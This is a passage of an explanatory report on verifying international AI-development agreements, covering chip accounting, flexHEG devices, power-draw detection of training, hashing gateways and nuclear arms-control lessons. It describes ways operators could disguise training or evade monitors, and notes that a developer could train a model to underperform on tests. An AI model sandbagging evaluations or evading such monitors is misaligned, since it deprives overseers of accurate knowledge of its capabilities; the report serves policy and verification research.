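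| Interviews | Whether staff accounts agree | Staff and their government | Nearly ready; some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Communications, spies' reports and other sources | Possibly nobody in the country concerned | In use; third parties may find the evidence hard to confirm |

Inspectors might use the sensors to account for a data centre's chip use. Suppose it has 1,000 chips and runs for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. The company reports what the chips did, and inspectors repeat random samples of that work on a secure computer to check the results. If they can account for 700,000 chip-hours, the remaining 20,000 could provide about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP of training at the speed assumed above, far below the level the draft treaty would ban.

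If the data centre had 100,000 chips and the inspectors did equally well, the unexplained time could provide 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times the banned amount. The inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the month's work to rule out a violation. They therefore need much greater accuracy to check the largest data centres, where the most capable models are likely to come from.

Combining several methods should help. If three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, together they would have an 87.5% chance. That would be enough to deter a government tempted to skip a safety test, but not quite the 90% needed to deter the secret model in the earlier example. The benefit disappears if all three methods miss the same violations. For example, power meters and network taps in declared buildings would both miss activity in an undeclared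 one.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until there has been much more research. The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. That assurance would probably be weaker in China than in the United States, because a Chinese employee who reported a secret government project to foreigners would run a terrible risk. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might help those who could get out.

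### Methods for three goals

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start from what governments might want to know.

Inspectors could check where AI chips are by counting them and installing cameras, which needs no new technology but does need the owners to let them in. They could also estimate a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the signal has to travel both ways, a chip that replies within four milliseconds must be within about 600 kilometres of the server. However, this method relies on a secret digital key that identifies the chip. Someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and current chips may not protect it well enough.

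To check that known chips are not training a large model, inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but restrict their connection to everything else. The connection could still carry a chatbot's answers, which are only text, but not the enormous amounts of data that chips must exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, but they would not have to read any code. Scher and Thiergart worry that developers will get better at splitting a training run among distant groups of chips, which would make the limit less reliable and small sites more important.

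A government could test a foreign company's AI model without seeing the model or revealing its test questions. Some processors have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. The government would put its questions there, the company would put in its model, and the test would produce a score. However, existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and a poor test would be uninformative even if the chip were perfectly secure.

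The researchers found that most of the methods they examined still needed years of research, but they were fairly optimistic because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector can confirm the location of a rack of chips in person, without technology that verifies it remotely.

### Guarantees on the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are an ambitious attempt to do without the inspector. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" would see all the data and instructions going in and out, and would work as follows:

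1. It records details of the work, such as how many operations the chip performs for a training run.
2. It exchanges signed and encrypted records with the processors on the other chips in the run.
3. Together they produce a summary, such as a statement that the run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, without disclosing the exact figure or the code.
4. If anybody tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys, after which it can no longer sign such statements. It could also disable the chip permanently.

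The design would be public so that every government could examine it. Chip makers would have to include the devices, owners would have to accept them, and each government would have to trust the factories that made them. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking any large training job that lacks a licence. Governments could require several states to approve such a job.

Support for enforcement would be hard to win. A company may accept a device that reports on its work but reject one that a foreign government could use to stop that work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. This would prevent one state from acting alone, but if all parties had to agree, one state could protect a violator.

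Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their devices is feasible, but early versions might be less secure and handle only simple rules. The devices could prove that a model scored below some level on a test, but not that the score reflected its real abilities. A developer could train its model to perform badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that work despite this a very difficult open problem. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version within two years and then fit it to existing chips. The work described in the verification papers of 2026 is more modest, consisting of designs, simulations and tests on single chips.

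### The experiments of 2026

Much of the new research concerns electricity. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a current probe to distinguish AI training from other workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that the method was 97% accurate on types of model it had not seen before. The method did worse against some attempts to disguise the workload.

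Kimpson recorded the current that one Nvidia H200 chip drew during permitted work, then had a program flag any readings that looked different, so the program needed no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training he had tried to disguise. When he hid 188 bursts of training among permitted work, it detected them all, typically within three seconds.

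The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if monitors on 32,000 chips each raised false alarms that often, inspectors would get about 3,600 an hour. They would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating.

The method also depends on an accurate first recording. If the operator corrupted it, the monitor could miss training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors would usually notice if they had left out some permitted work by mistake, because the monitor would raise constant alarms. Kimpson used a very small model on one chip, and did not test an operator who adjusted tactics to evade the monitor.

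Inspectors are more likely to be allowed to put a meter on a building's power supply than a probe on every chip. During large training runs, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Chips answering users' questions produce no such rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) adapted a sonar method to follow the rhythm even when it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

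They also tried eight kinds of concealment. Only one weakened the method, which still caught at least 87% of runs over a full day. In small experiments, this disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. If the same were true of a 10²⁶ run, the developer would need between 62,000 and 118,000 chips instead of 32,000, and the site would be easier to find by satellite. But all the power data came from a simulation, and machines doing other work in a similar rhythm could also set off the detector.

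*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway that all data entering or leaving a data centre would pass through. The gateway would compute a short code, called a hash, for each piece of data. The same data always produces the same hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it. Inspectors would keep the hashes, while the company would keep the data. Later, the inspectors could choose some hashes at random and have a secure facility check the matching data against what the company had declared.

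Inspectors would not need to check every record. If a company misreported a fraction *p* of its records, the chance of finding at least one false record in *k* random checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would find at least one false record 96% of the time, however many records there were in total. The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving the building unnoticed, so inspectors would also have to watch for other ways out. It would not directly stop the training itself. The gateway is still a design, though a small team of engineers could probably build a demonstration in a few months.

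### What carries over from nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium, which are physical, scarce and hard to make. Advanced AI chips share some of these traits. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates an essential step in making the chips, that three companies make the necessary memory, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The two think governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building.

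Arms control also offers tested rules about access, and Scher describes several of them. Nuclear treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and banned interference with them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another, which has no right to refuse, although no country has ever used this power. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, which suggests that private ownership need not prevent close supervision.

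But AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that matter for inspection:

- **Software is easy to copy.** An inspector can count missiles and come back a year later to see whether any have gone. Somebody who copies a trained model leaves the original where it was, so a count proves nothing. Limits have to apply before or during training, or to the computers that run the model afterwards.
- **The same chip has harmless and dangerous uses.** Uranium for most power stations is much less enriched than uranium for bombs, and inspectors can measure the difference. A chip that translates emails today can train a forbidden model tomorrow without any physical change, which is why researchers are trying to recognise training from its electrical rhythm.
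- **Companies own most of the equipment.** Governments control their own warheads. AI chips belong to many companies, which rent them to customers in other countries and have commercial secrets to protect from each other as well as from foreign states.
- **The dangerous amount keeps shrinking.** The quantity of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall by two thirds every year.

AI systems may soon do much of the research too. Inspectors can interview a few thousand human experts, but Scher notes that AI systems doing this work would be trivially easy to copy and much harder to detect. He adds that monitoring these systems closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections.

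The International Atomic Energy Agency is also weaker than advocates of an AI version sometimes suppose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the agency works with the consent of states and cannot enforce its findings alone. The paper also considers the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review each other's compliance. Such reviews might suit AI incident reporting, where governments mainly need to know whether each country's rules work, but a review every few years would be far too slow to catch a 90-day training run.

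### What changes if China takes part

If China stayed outside an agreement, other countries could still watch it with satellites, follow chip sales, gather intelligence and test its open-weight models. The smallest site that satellites reliably find has about 10,000 chips, so these countries could hope to notice a 90-day training run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 30 times the limit in the draft treaty. This estimate assumes that China isn't hiding the site.

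If China joined, it could let inspectors enter data centres and interview employees, share electricity records, and permit flights over suspicious sites. Inspectors could then check sites of a few hundred chips, if they knew where the sites were. But China could join without declaring every site. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as the dangerous amount of compute shrinks.

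If a member country turns away inspectors it agreed to admit, the other members can treat the refusal as a violation, as Baker and colleagues note governments do in nuclear non-proliferation. The other members would not have to prove what was in the building. They could not treat a refusal by a country outside the agreement the same way, because that country never promised to admit inspectors.

Control of the supply chain gives outsiders some leverage without Chinese consent. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, VOA reported. But neither Taiwan, home of TSMC, nor the Netherlands, home of ASML, signed it. China also has its own advanced chip maker, SMIC, whose output would be hard to track from outside. The more China replaces foreign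 chips, the more an agreement would need its cooperation.

Beijing would likewise have to observe American data centres from a distance if Washington refused access. It could use public permits and company reports to learn more than Washington can learn about China, but those records would not show what the chips were doing.

### The fear of exposing secrets

An inspector with enough access to catch cheating may also have enough access to steal a model. Even a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets in a war. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty risks leaking sensitive information. In September 2026, Trump rejected the idea of sharing technology with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News). Inspection differs from sharing, but a president who holds that view is unlikely to welcome Chinese engineers into an American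 data centre.

One option is to rely on crude measurements, such as a building's power use. A meter outside can suggest that a company is training a model, and it doesn't reveal the model or its data. But crude measurements leave more doubt. If the readings are suspicious, someone has to investigate, and the company may have to disclose more to clear itself.

Another reply is to let inspectors see only the conclusion. The hashes in Cankaya and colleagues' design, the protected area in a processor and the summaries from a flexHEG are all meant to do this. Stating only that a run was below a limit also helps in a close race, because a rival learns that the company kept its promise but not how near it is to the frontier. Scher suggests having an AI system read a company's code and report only possible violations. The inspectors would then have to trust that AI to recognise forbidden work and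 resist manipulation.

Companies and inspectors will each distrust devices built by the other, since companies will worry about spying and inspectors about false reports. Cankaya and colleagues have a partial answer. A simple optical splitter would let the company see every signal that their gateway sends to the inspectors and check that only hashes were leaving, so neither side would need to trust a processor built by the other.

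Governments can also limit how much they expose by narrowing what they check. Rules that covered only the largest projects would exempt most companies and universities. A duty to report incidents would require still less access, and a promise to test open-weight models would require none.

The methods now available for checking stricter limits, such as having inspectors count chips, tend to be the most intrusive, while those that protect secrets better need more research. Waiting for them also carries risks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats can advance faster and its rival has less time to respond. In the main example, countries can afford enough monitoring to sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the pause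 unworkable from the start. The scenario is invented, but it shows why cheaper monitoring could decide whether an agreement is possible. Baker and colleagues want governments and companies to begin with pilot projects in which experts try to defeat the monitoring equipment, so that negotiators know what it can do before they have to rely on it.
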